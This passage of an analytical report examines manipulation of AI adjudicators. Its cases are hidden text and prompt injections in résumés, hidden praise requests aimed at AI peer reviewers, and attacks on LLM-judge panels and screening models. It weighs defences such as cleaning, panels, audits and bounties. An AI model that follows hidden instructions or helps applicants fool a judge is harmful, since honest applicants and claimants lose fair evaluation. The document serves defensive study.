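Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which is true only if the software missed more résumés than it wrongly flagged. They found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that both methods had cleared, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%. The true share could be anywhere from slightly below 1% to 4%.

Most of these résumés did not contain hidden instructions, although Duke University's press release, Kingery (2026), *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes them that way. In more than 90%, the hidden text was professional content such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a prompt injection, meaning a hidden instruction. Hiding skills is a much older trick that works on simple keyword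 software, and applicants were already using it in 2019, when the data begin.

In the dataset that covers the whole period, the share of résumés flagged for hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either idea.

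The press release instead reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over those months, the share of résumés with hidden text in the researchers' other dataset fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%. The sevenfold rise probably refers to the estimated number of résumés with hidden text. If so, hireEZ must have been handling about ten times as many résumés by the end. Its reviewers had more hidden text to deal with, even though a typical applicant was no more likely to use it.

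Hidden instructions to chatbots may be an exception to the decline. They made up 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the more recent dataset and 4.3% in the longer one. An increase would fit the recruiters' impression, reported in October 2025, that such instructions had increased sharply that year. But the datasets come from different sources, so the comparison is weak evidence of growth.

The researchers found only instructions in readable language, and none of the odd strings of text that an automated search tends to produce. Applicants seem to have copied or improvised their instructions, which would have taken almost no effort to find.

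### Why other figures run from 1% to 41%

ManpowerGroup, the largest US staffing firm, detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*. In the same article, the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. A month later, Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reported that 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters.

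Greenhouse's 1% matches the hireEZ result, and both count only résumés that seem to contain a deliberate trick. ManpowerGroup counts hidden text of any kind. At hireEZ, that broader definition raised the share from 1% to 2%, but ManpowerGroup's share is still five times as high. ManpowerGroup may attract different applicants, or its software may pick up more harmless leftover text. As a staffing firm, it also benefits if employers believe it catches a lot of cheats.

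The survey's 41% figure can hardly be explained just by the fact that it counts people rather than résumés, and includes anyone who has tried hidden text even once. If 41% of applicants accounted for the 1% of résumés with hidden text, and everyone applied equally often, those applicants would have used it in only about one in 41 of their applications. Someone who has taken the trouble to add hidden text will probably use the same file more often than that.

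More likely, many respondents understood the question too broadly, for example as asking whether they had added keywords from the job advert. Paoli (2025), in *'Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters'*, reports that the figure reached 65% in IT. But in the hireEZ data, technology applicants hid text at close to the average rate, between 1.0% and 1.3%. Greenhouse also has an interest in an alarming figure, because it sells hiring software and used the survey to argue that hiring needs fixing.

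In the same survey, 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught an applicant hiding a prompt in a résumé. This fits the lower estimates, because if 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who inspects 25 of them closely has a 22% chance of finding at least one.

The résumé counts are better evidence than the survey. They suggest that roughly one résumé in 100 contains deliberately hidden text, and perhaps one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction. Even these counts may overstate how many applicants were trying to cheat. One of the researchers told Duke that some may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

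### A trick can spread without working

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone. Applicants judge it by whether they get interviews. The Star describes a recent graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 more after adding hidden instructions. Luck would seldom produce such a difference for any one person, but newspapers are more likely to feature people who had a striking success.

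Suppose 1,000 people add hidden text to their résumés that has no effect, and each applies for 30 jobs, with a 5% chance of an interview for each job. About 16 of them will get five or more interviews by luck. Those 16 have a success to post about, while the others will probably blame the job market. A useless trick can therefore become popular. It can also hurt applicants, since some recruiters reject anyone they catch using it.

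Hidden keywords may help applicants somewhat. *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that a ManpowerGroup executive said they work but "might contribute 10% or 15% of the variability" between accepted and rejected résumés. It is unclear what data the executive based this on.

A trick that works can stop working once many people use it. In hiring, employers have a limited number of interviews to give, so the candidates who use a trick can't all benefit from it. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the benefit collapsed when many did.

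Insurance differs from hiring because an insurer can approve every claim that uses a helpful wording. One clinic's success doesn't reduce another's chances, at least until the insurer notices the cost. An exploit with the same number of users could therefore do far more damage in insurance claims than in hiring.

### Copied instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden text asking AI reviewers for praise in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, an online archive, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such manuscripts from searches of arXiv that month and none from the same searches on four other archives.

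The 18 manuscripts contained only six different texts. Seven had identical wording, and an eighth differed only in a short opening addressed to AI reviewers. Two others combined, word for word, two texts that appeared separately elsewhere. Lin interprets the repetition as a sign that authors were sharing the texts, which fits the account of the author who got the idea from X.

Lin's method probably exaggerates the amount of copying, because searching for known phrases misses original wordings. It would also miss any author who hid an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and removed it before posting the paper publicly. Lin therefore treats 18 papers as a minimum, not as an estimate of how common the practice is.

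Some authors said they were only trying to catch lazy reviewers who broke the rules by giving papers to an AI. The author who spoke to the Blog of the APA compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a co-worker who keeps stealing it, since nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules. This author also believed that an earlier paper had been rejected because of an AI-written review that the editors did nothing about.

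The grievance may be fair, but calling the hidden text a trap is a weak defence. Lin points out that a real trap wouldn't need to benefit the author, and every one of these texts did. Praise also doesn't show that a reviewer used an AI, because human reviewers write favourable reviews too. The author replied that a reviewer would notice an odd instruction and get around it. But the organisers of ICML 2026 used hidden text that asked only for inconspicuous phrases, and it caught hundreds of reviewers.

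ICML had already ruled in 2025, in its *Publication Ethics*, that hiding text to get a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even if the reviewers weren't allowed to use AI. The conference compares it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. It accepts hidden text meant only to detect AI use. The organisers found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers of 2025 but didn't reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They reported the cases to the conference's board instead. ICLR's 2026 policy also treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues.

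Since then, it has become harder to tell whether more authors are hiding instructions in their papers, because conference organisers now hide text in papers too. The Transmitter reports that a reviewer for NeurIPS 2026 initially rejected a paper over hidden text that he thought the authors had inserted. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it on Reddit. Any count of hidden instructions in 2026 conference papers would have to separate the organisers' text from the authors'.

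The ICML trap also shows how unevenly knowledge spreads. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method was public for almost the entire review period and wasn't hard to get around. The trap still caught hundreds of reviewers. Others may have heard about it and avoided it, so the number who learned of it in time is unknown.

### Many services, one model

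If 50 employers screen applicants with the same AI model, an applicant who finds a flaw in it may be able to exploit it at all 50, whereas learning how to please one human recruiter teaches an applicant little about how to please the next.

A shared model can also make it worthwhile to search for a flaw. In the clinic example, finding the wording cost $50,000, and the clinic needed 770 claims to break even. A clinic that sends 200 claims to each of five insurers won't recover that sum from any one of them. If all five use the same model and the wording works on each, the clinic can use it on 1,000 claims and make a profit of $15,000.

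When employers share a model, exploits also do more harm to people who don't cheat. If 50 employers use different screeners, an honest applicant might fall behind the cheats at a few and be judged fairly by the rest, but if they all use the same model, the applicant could fall behind everywhere. Second opinions also become less useful, because an outside appeals body that used the same model as a platform would probably repeat many of the platform's mistakes.

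However, two services that use the same model can behave differently, because each operator writes its own instructions and many process the file before the model sees it. Zhang and colleagues note that résumé screeners often sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. This sorting may remove a hidden command but keep a hidden skill. Hidden skills therefore probably work at more employers than hidden commands do, whichever model the employers use. This may be one reason applicants prefer them.

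Some flaws also carry over between models. Researchers showed in 2024 that text found by experimenting on one model could also raise the scores that other models gave. In the closest result from 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested their hidden instructions on several frontier models shortly before the ICML submission deadline, and most of the models followed them more than 80% of the time.

Those instructions asked for harmless phrases, though, not a better score. Requests for praise work much less reliably across models. For instance, the hidden text that Li, Xiong and colleagues used raised scores far more often with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-5.4. Developers may have trained some models to resist obviously self-serving requests, while leaving them willing to follow others.

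Quirks that need no instruction could carry over more widely, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The three models in Kota's test of betting contracts tended to fail on the same questions. But even models from the same developer can have different weaknesses, as the two Gemini models in *Jagged Judges* did. So someone who practises on one model can't be sure a tactic will work on its successor, let alone on a competitor's model.

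When many services share a model, its developer can protect all of them with one repair, but the repair helps only the services that move to the new version. A betting platform committed to a fixed model or a grading company using a cheap old one may not switch.

An operator that discovers an exploit can often block it locally by changing its instructions or filtering the files, but it has little reason to tell its competitors. An insurer that quietly stops paying for a certain wording saves money while its rivals keep paying. The billing company that found the wording sees the change in its payments and can use the wording with other insurers.

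## What adjudicators can do, and what it costs honest users

An adjudicator can make an exploit less profitable by stopping it from working, catching more of the people who use it, or making it more expensive to find. Each method also affects honest filers, who are usually the majority.

### Cleaning submissions

A cleaning program looks for words that software can extract from a file but a person can't see on the page, and either removes them or flags the file. The detector in *PhantomLint* (2025) found the hidden text in all 26 test documents (16 PDFs and 10 web pages). The researchers had created those documents with hiding methods they already knew, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch other methods. The many ways to hide text include comments in a web page's code and fonts that display one character while software reads another, both of which *CrackedPDFs* (2026)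 mentions.

Honest files often contain invisible text. Scanners commonly add a hidden text layer to make documents searchable, and authors add image descriptions for blind readers. A subcontractor who scans a signed change order may submit hidden text without knowing it. An operator therefore can't reject every file that contains hidden text, and may instead look for explicit instructions to the model. But such a filter would miss most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés, since over 90% of it contained no explicit instructions.

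An operator can also warn the grading model about manipulation or have a separate model screen each submission. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested both. Warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most graders other than Claude. A screening model called PIGuard did better, catching 94% of answers with hand-written instructions, 88% of those with instructions refined by another model, and 78% of those with misleading examples of marking. A second screening model caught 96% of the hand-written instructions but only 3% of the misleading examples, so a screening model that catches familiar attacks may miss new ones.

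Even with PIGuard, the misleading examples raised marks in 15–23% of attempts, depending on the grader. These figures assume that the school can remove the added text from every flagged answer and grade it again.

Cleaning also does nothing about exploits that use only visible wording.

### Comparing cases instead of scoring them

Instead of asking a model to mark each essay out of ten, an adjudicator can ask it which of two essays is better and build a ranking from many such choices. Each essay gives the model a reference point for judging the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research in which comparisons agreed better with human judgements than individual scores did, and models that scored one text at a time were easier to fool with text written to mislead them.

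Style sways AI judges more when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the comparisons. When the models scored each answer separately, it overtook the other answer only 9% of the time.

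Some of that resistance may arise because separate scores are less sensitive to differences of any kind. In another test, of equally good answers, separate scores tied 85–93% of the time. In comparisons, the models declared a tie at most 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed it. The tied scores were correct, but Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers one at a time can also miss subtle differences in quality. A student with a slightly better essay may get no credit for it.

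In a comparison, though, that student may win or lose by luck. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the scores that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave to paired answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, respectively. When asked to compare the answers, the same models still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again.

Comparisons also cost more. Scoring 1,000 essays takes 1,000 runs, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 999,000. At half a cent a run, that is $5 against about $5,000, although an exam board could compare only a sample of the pairs. Comparisons don't suit every case, either. An insurer deciding whether it owes a clinic $2,000 doesn't need to know whether another clinic's claim is better.

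If an exam board is good at removing hidden commands from essay files, those commands are a smaller risk than writing styles that sway the AI grader, so the board should probably score essays one at a time. Comparing essays with each other is easier to justify when the board can't remove the commands.

### Panels of models

If an exploit works on only one model in a panel, the other models can outvote that one. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested four kinds of prompt injection against panels of models with different designs. The injections succeeded 15–27% of the time against panels of five models and 10–19% of the time against panels of seven. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports that the same attacks got past individual defences 32–67% of the time and describes the mixed panel as the strongest defence in that study. Preliminary experiments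 in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that a panel drawn from one model family helps much less, because its members tend to make the same mistakes.

Models from different families share some mistakes too. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models judging AI-written feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers used these verdicts to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. Majority voting reduced the largest error in these estimates only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

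Lowering the number of votes needed to reject helps when judges approve too much. Suppose each of 14 judges independently catches 25% of invalid feedback and wrongly rejects 4% of valid feedback. Requiring a majority to reject would catch only about 1% of the invalid feedback, while requiring four judges would catch 48% and wrongly reject just 0.2% of the valid feedback. Real judges share mistakes, so valid feedback that confuses one is likely to confuse others. An insurer that let any four of 14 models block a payment would catch more undeserved claims, but it would also block some honest ones, especially those that are unusual.

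### Human review

A person who reads the page never sees hidden text, and can call a supplier or ask for the original document. But reviewers often start from the model's summary, which an exploit may already have affected. Reviewers who look only at the top of a ranking may never see the honest applicants whom others have pushed down. Kingery notes that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, which protects employers from hiring an obvious cheat but doesn't help an applicant who never reaches that stage.

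Grading models seldom report hidden text, so they are a poor guide to which files a person should open. Wanjura and colleagues recommend having an LLM judge review the grading transcripts in high-stakes work, but a judge from the same model family as the grader may miss the same things.

An operator can measure how often its reviewers defer to the model by giving them some drafts with deliberately wrong verdicts. Suppose they correct 30% of these. In the clinic example, the wording worth $100 per claim would be worth $70. After the $30 expected penalty and $5 of staff time, the clinic would still make $35, so this amount of review wouldn't stop it.

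People can also measure a model's overall accuracy instead of checking its cases one by one. The AICET team spent about 200 person-hours labelling feedback from five models and used the results to correct for each judge's bias, which reduced the largest error to 1.2%. The team could then estimate how much of a model's feedback was valid overall, but a school couldn't use this method to find which student had received the wrong mark.

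### Random audits with penalties

In a random audit, someone re-examines a sample of cases in depth and penalises the filers who cheated. In the clinic example, each use of the exploit gains $95 on average before penalties ($100 minus $5 of staff time). With a penalty of $3,000, cheating stops paying when:

chance of being caught and punished × $3,000 > $95

The chance therefore has to exceed 95 ÷ 3,000, or about 3.2%. The insurer must audit a larger share of claims than that, because some audits will miss the exploit and some penalties will be overturned. If auditors recognise half the exploits and half the penalties are upheld, it must audit about 12.7% of claims, or roughly one in eight.

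The required rate rises quickly if the clinic has more to gain:

| Situation | Gain before penalties | Penalty | Share that must be caught and punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 claim | $95 | $3,000 | 3.2% |
| $2,000 claim, exploit used only on borderline claims, where it adds 50 points | $995 | $3,000 | 33% |
| $40,000 claim | $1,995 | $3,000 | 67% |
| $100,000 claim | $4,995 | $3,000 | No share is enough |
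| $40,000 claim, penalty of 1.5 times the claim | $1,995 | $60,000 | 3.3% |

A fixed penalty stops working once a claim exceeds about $60,000. A penalty proportional to the claim solves that problem, but it doesn't help against a filer who can recognise borderline claims. Against that filer, the insurer would also have to concentrate its audits on borderline claims.

Audits deter very little if the insurer only takes back the undeserved payment. The clinic then loses its $100 advantage when caught and keeps it otherwise, so cheating pays until the insurer catches 95% of uses. This is a serious problem for exploits that are only visible wording, because while a forged change order justifies a penalty, few people would fine a clinic $3,000 for writing a sentence that happens to get a favorable decision from a model.

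Audits can penalize honest filers by mistake. Suppose an honest clinic files 10,000 claims a year, the insurer audits 12.7% of them, auditors wrongly see cheating in 1% of those, and half of the resulting penalties stand. The clinic would pay about six penalties a year, or roughly $19,000, and have to produce records for about 1,270 claims. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a filer who risks a penalty either way has less to lose by cheating.

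### Changing the model

An exploit may stop working when the operator changes the model. Suppose a billing company files 10,000 claims a year and learns only from which ones the insurer pays. It needs about 3,200 claims, or nearly four months, to detect that a wording raises its payment rate by five percentage points. An insurer that changed its model every three months might keep the company from ever finding such a wording. But if the company can test wordings privately on the same model, it can have one ready on the first day and would recover the $50,000 cost of the search in about four weeks.

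A new model may also be easier to fool. Li, Filippov and colleagues developed model-refined instructions on Gemini 3 Flash. These instructions seldom worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they raised the marks given by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 38–50% of the time, depending on the subject.

Changing the model frequently is also unfair in a way that audits aren't, because two clinics with identical claims may get different decisions a week apart. A contractor who chose the AI Arbitrator after testing a case on the simulator may find that a different model decides the case. The operator also has to test every new version, and if it rushes, it may replace a known flaw with an unknown one.

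### The Kenya experiment

An adjudicator can anticipate manipulation when designing its rule, instead of reacting to it later. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a test of this approach with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. It is the newest full account of an experiment the researchers first described in 2018. Some lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use and paid people if their phone use looked like that of a certain kind of person.

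They first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed their normal habits. In others the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change:

cost = ½ × c × (change)²

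Here c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If a rule pays b cents per unit, a person does best by changing the behaviour by b ÷ c units. The estimate of c was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so paying one cent for each would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

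The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. They compared a standard rule, which used whatever predicted best under normal conditions, with a manipulation-aware rule, which also accounted for the estimated costs of manipulation. To predict income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per call made and subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the weight on sent texts to 0.107 cents. Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what each change would earn.

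Payments typically missed the correct amount by $3.78 when the standard rule was kept secret. Disclosing that rule raised the error by 23%, to $4.64. The error was $4.13 when the manipulation-aware rule was disclosed, 9.3% higher than under the secret standard rule. This increase was about 8% in the 2020 version by Björkegren and colleagues, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

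These rules were weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The manipulation-aware rule was clearly better across all the guesses combined, but its advantage for income alone could have been due to chance. Participants had only a week for each challenge. A determined cheat would have longer, though few real applicants get a calculator that tells them exactly what to do.

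The researchers also simulated the usual alternative, retraining a standard rule each time people adapt to it. After about four rounds, this did nearly as well as the manipulation-aware rule, but then it got worse. For guessing intelligence, it eventually did worse than before any retraining.

### What carries over to language models

The main lesson for language models is to give less weight to features that are easy to fake. Sending texts takes some effort, but another model can make a claim longer, more confident or better organised with almost none. When c is close to zero, even a small reward for a feature produces a huge change in it. An AI adjudicator should therefore rely as little as possible on style and as much as possible on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a supplier's confirmation or a laboratory result. But it shouldn't ignore everything that people can manipulate. In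 the researchers' simulations, dropping the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate sometimes made predictions worse, because those behaviours still carried information.

The formula can't be applied directly to an LLM judge. The Kenyan rules had at most three inputs with known weights, and the researchers could lower the weight on texts by changing a number. An LLM judge has no such number for confidence or length. Its operator can tell it to ignore length, but Tripathi's models favoured wordy answers even when instructed not to. Rewriting one sentence can also change several features at once, and nobody has a complete list of the features that affect the verdict.

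An operator can still copy the method of paying people to change one feature at a time and measuring how far the verdict moves. Asking people to guess what each change would cost them may also be a cheap way to start. In simulations in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), guessed costs gave an income rule about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs did, but gave an intelligence rule none. The appendix also adapts the method to settings where people already manipulate the existing rule, as is probably normal in medical billing.

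### The dispute over secrecy

Keeping a decision rule secret makes it harder to discover how to exploit it. When the Kenyan participants didn't know the rule, only 39% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the direction that earned money, compared with 75% when they did. Uncertainty can also deter people who dislike risk, because they might pay for a change that turns out to be useless. Technology companies argue that disclosing their rules would make their decisions worse. Once even a few users know a rule, it can leak to everyone.

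But secrecy only slows down someone who can file many times. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* cites a Bloomberg report about a swindler who spent several months working out a phone lender's rule with data from 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The SIM cards let one person file repeatedly. A borrower with a single phone couldn't have worked out the rule this way, which illustrates Kleinberg and Raghavan's warning that secrecy favours insiders.

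Withholding the reasons for a decision conflicts with people's right to an explanation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them. A clinic that doesn't know why an insurer denied its claim can't tell whether to send a missing record, appeal or give up.

An operator can resolve part of this dispute by disclosing some kinds of information but not others. An insurer can publish a list of the evidence it requires, which mainly helps people with sound claims. It can do this without publishing its exact prompt or letting anyone test unlimited drafts on its model. Unlimited testing mainly helps people who are searching for a quirk. Independent researchers do need access to the model to find flaws, but an insurer could give them access through a bounty programme, for example, without giving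 it to every filer.

The Kenyan result weakens the case for total secrecy, because a rule designed for disclosure lost much less accuracy than an ordinary one. But it doesn't show that an operator can safely publish an existing rule. Colombia's poverty score, which had no protection against manipulation, became unreliable soon after local officials obtained the formula.

### False accusations, delay and suspicion

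Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent people when few people cheat. Figures from Li, Filippov and colleagues imply that the PIGuard detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If it did equally well on 10,000 résumés, 1% of which contained deliberately hidden text, it would flag at most 94 guilty applicants and about 40 innocent ones, so roughly three in ten of those flagged would be innocent. If the employer cared only about hidden instructions, which appeared in perhaps one résumé in 1,000, the detector would flag about nine guilty applicants and the same 40 innocent ones.

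A person can clear many of those 40 by opening the file. That won't clear an applicant who used a template without knowing it contained hidden text, because the text is there. The fairest response is probably to remove the hidden text and judge the rest. But then an applicant who hides text on purpose loses nothing by trying, so an employer that wants to deter cheating has to risk punishing some honest applicants for their templates.

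Delay can cost more than a penalty. A suspended seller who makes $500 a day loses $5,000 during a ten-day check, whether or not the appeal was honest. Demands for proof are most burdensome in small cases. Two hours spent finding original documents, at $50 an hour, cost $100, which hardly matters in a $60,000 construction claim but is half of a $200 medical bill. Some people with valid small claims will give up, and the adjudicator may count the drop in claims as a success against fraud.

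A warning can also change how a reviewer reads an honest file. If the software marks a claim as suspicious, a busy reviewer may look for reasons to agree. The same deference lets undeserved approvals through. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. They relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. An insurer that suspects every polished record may likewise underpay a doctor who kept good notes. Doctors' organisations say something similar about automatic downcoding.

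## Paying people to report flaws

A bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it. If money is all that matters to someone who already holds an exploit, they will report it when:

bounty > g × uses left

As before, g is the holder's average gain per use of the exploit. The uses left are those still possible before the operator repairs the flaw or somebody else reports it. The discovery cost doesn't matter because the holder has already paid it.

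In the clinic example, g is $65. The lowest bounty a holder would accept depends on how many claims they have and how long the exploit lasts:

| Holder | Uses left | Lowest acceptable bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with 100 claims, flaw never repaired | 100 | $6,500 |
| Billing company with 10,000 claims a year, flaw lasts a year | 10,000 | $650,000 |
| Same company, somebody else reports the flaw after a month | about 830 | $54,000 |
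| Same company, insurer notices 1% of uses and repairs the flaw the first time | about 100 | $6,500 |
| Outsider with no claims and no buyer | 0 | Any payment |

An insurer would save little by paying the billing company in the second row to report its exploit. Each use costs the insurer $100, and it recovers an average of $30 in penalties, so 10,000 uses cost it $700,000. The company would want $650,000 to give up the exploit, so the insurer would save at most $50,000. Such a payment would also encourage other companies to look for flaws. Bounties are therefore better suited to outsiders, such as researchers and students, and to small parties with few cases.

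For an outsider who hasn't found a flaw yet, searching is worthwhile if the bounty, multiplied by the chance of being the first to report a valid flaw, exceeds the cost of the search. With a $6,500 bounty and a one-in-four chance, the expected payout is about $1,600, which would cover a $500 automated search but not a $50,000 one. Cheaper searches make exploits more common, but they also make bounties more effective.

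Outsiders who report flaws can make searching less profitable for a repeat filer that never reports anything. If they usually report a flaw within a month, the billing company earns $54,000 from it and barely recovers the $50,000 it spent searching. If they take two weeks, it earns about $25,000 and loses money on the search. This works only for flaws that outsiders can also find. A billing company learns which claims are borderline from its own payment records, which no outsider has.

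### Prices and duplicates in software bounties

Software companies have paid bounties for years, often much less than a flaw is worth to an attacker. According to *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018), the grey-market price of a critical flaw can be 10 to 100 times the bounty. At the time, Apple offered at most $200,000, while a broker reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain ways around the iPhone's restrictions. Many bounties are far smaller. Bhatia, Sivashankar and colleagues built a test of AI systems' cybersecurity skills around 40 real bounties, which had paid between $10 and $30,485.

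Operators of AI adjudicators may face less competition from exploit brokers than phone makers do. A flaw in a popular phone is valuable to buyers all over the world, but a flaw in one insurer's model is useful only to people who file claims with that insurer, unless other insurers use the same model.

A report's value to the operator depends on how soon the operator would have found the flaw itself, so it can differ from the price the flaw would fetch. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out that an organisation's own experts would have found some flaws before any attacker used them, and that reports of such flaws have little value. Suppose an insurer is losing $20,000 a month to an exploit. An immediate report saves at most $60,000 if the insurer's own tests would have caught the flaw in three months, but only about $5,000 if they would have caught it in a week.

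Several people are likely to report an easy flaw at once, and the operator would soon have found it anyway. Once the easy flaws are gone, the same bounty has to pay for a harder search. If a $500 search has a one-in-four chance of success, the bounty must be at least $2,000 for the searcher to break even on average. At one in forty, it must be at least $20,000. An operator that never raises its bounty may therefore stop receiving reports while flaws that are expensive to find remain.

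Payment also requires trust. Breidenbach and colleagues note that a company doesn't want to pay for a flaw before examining it, while the finder worries about revealing it and not being paid. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) say that most research on bounties has taken the point of view of the platforms and the companies that pay. Their own study surveyed the people who look for flaws.

### The exploit gap

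Breidenbach and colleagues looked for a way to make a small bounty compete with a valuable exploit. They worked on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Anyone who finds a serious flaw in one may be able to empty it, so an ordinary bounty has to be worth more than everything the contract holds.

The proposed solution is to have several programmers write the same contract independently and run all the versions together. The contract proceeds as long as the versions agree. When they disagree, it stops, returns the money to its owners and pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement. Stealing the money is harder than earning the bounty because a thief has to find an input that makes every version fail in the same way, not just one that breaks a single version.

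The exploit gap measures how much harder the thief's task is:

gap = chance that an input breaks at least one version ÷ chance that it breaks the combined program

Suppose a hacker has found a flaw in one version. She can claim the bounty now, or keep looking for a way to break them all and risk an honest hunter claiming it first. If flaws turn up at random at a steady rate, her chance of winning that race is 1 ÷ (α × gap + 1), where α is the honest hunters' combined speed divided by hers. She does better to report when:

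bounty > value of the exploit ÷ (α × gap + 1)

For a contract holding $1 million, with α equal to 1 and a gap of 99, any bounty over $10,000 is enough to make reporting a flaw the more profitable choice. Someone who already has an exploit that breaks every version would need a bounty of more than $1 million, but a large gap makes such an exploit unlikely.

Independent programmers often make the same mistakes, which weakens the protection from running several versions of a program. Breidenbach and colleagues reanalysed an old NASA experiment that had cast doubt on this approach. When two of three versions could outvote the third, the gap was only about 5 for some kinds of input. Requiring all three to agree made failures at least 75 times rarer than with a single program, and the average gap was about 4,400. At that gap, a bounty of about $230 could protect $1 million. The program stops more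 often when all three must agree, but smart-contract users can usually tolerate this.

An adjudicator could similarly run several models and send cases where their answers differ to a person. In Kota's test of betting contracts, all three models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence on about 1% of the questions, while the best single model was wrong on nearly 18%. As a rough estimate, the gap was therefore at least a factor of 17, and a bounty of about $5,500 could compete with an exploit worth $100,000 if honest hunters searched as fast as the cheat.

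That estimate is probably too optimistic, since these were ordinary questions and a cheat would choose inputs likely to fool all three models. People would also have had to decide more than half of the questions. And an adjudicator couldn't pay automatically for every disagreement, because two competent judges can disagree about a hard case, so anyone could collect the bounty by submitting one. With smart contracts, a disagreement between two versions proves that at least one has a flaw, because they should always give the same answer.

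### Contests with prizes

Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts AI competitions, has run a contest called "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", in which entrants wrote short essays and several LLM judges scored them. The entrants whose essays divided the judges most did best. According to *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, the aim was to see whether entrants could push individual judges into giving inflated scores far from the group's consensus.

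This made the contest easy to score, because nobody had to decide what grade each essay deserved. But an essay that fooled every judge equally would have scored badly, even though a student would find it the most useful.

A much broader contest began on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced a $500,000 prize fund for finding new safety problems and said OpenAI would publish a report and a dataset of confirmed findings. The target was the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. According to a copy of the rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), teams had three weeks to submit up to five findings and could use any method except retraining the model or altering its weights. The ten winners would each receive $50,000.

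Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and quality of method. A duplicate of a known problem scored 0 for novelty. A finding that needed manual adjustments to reproduce scored 1 for reproducibility, and a finding with a full set of automated tests scored 10.

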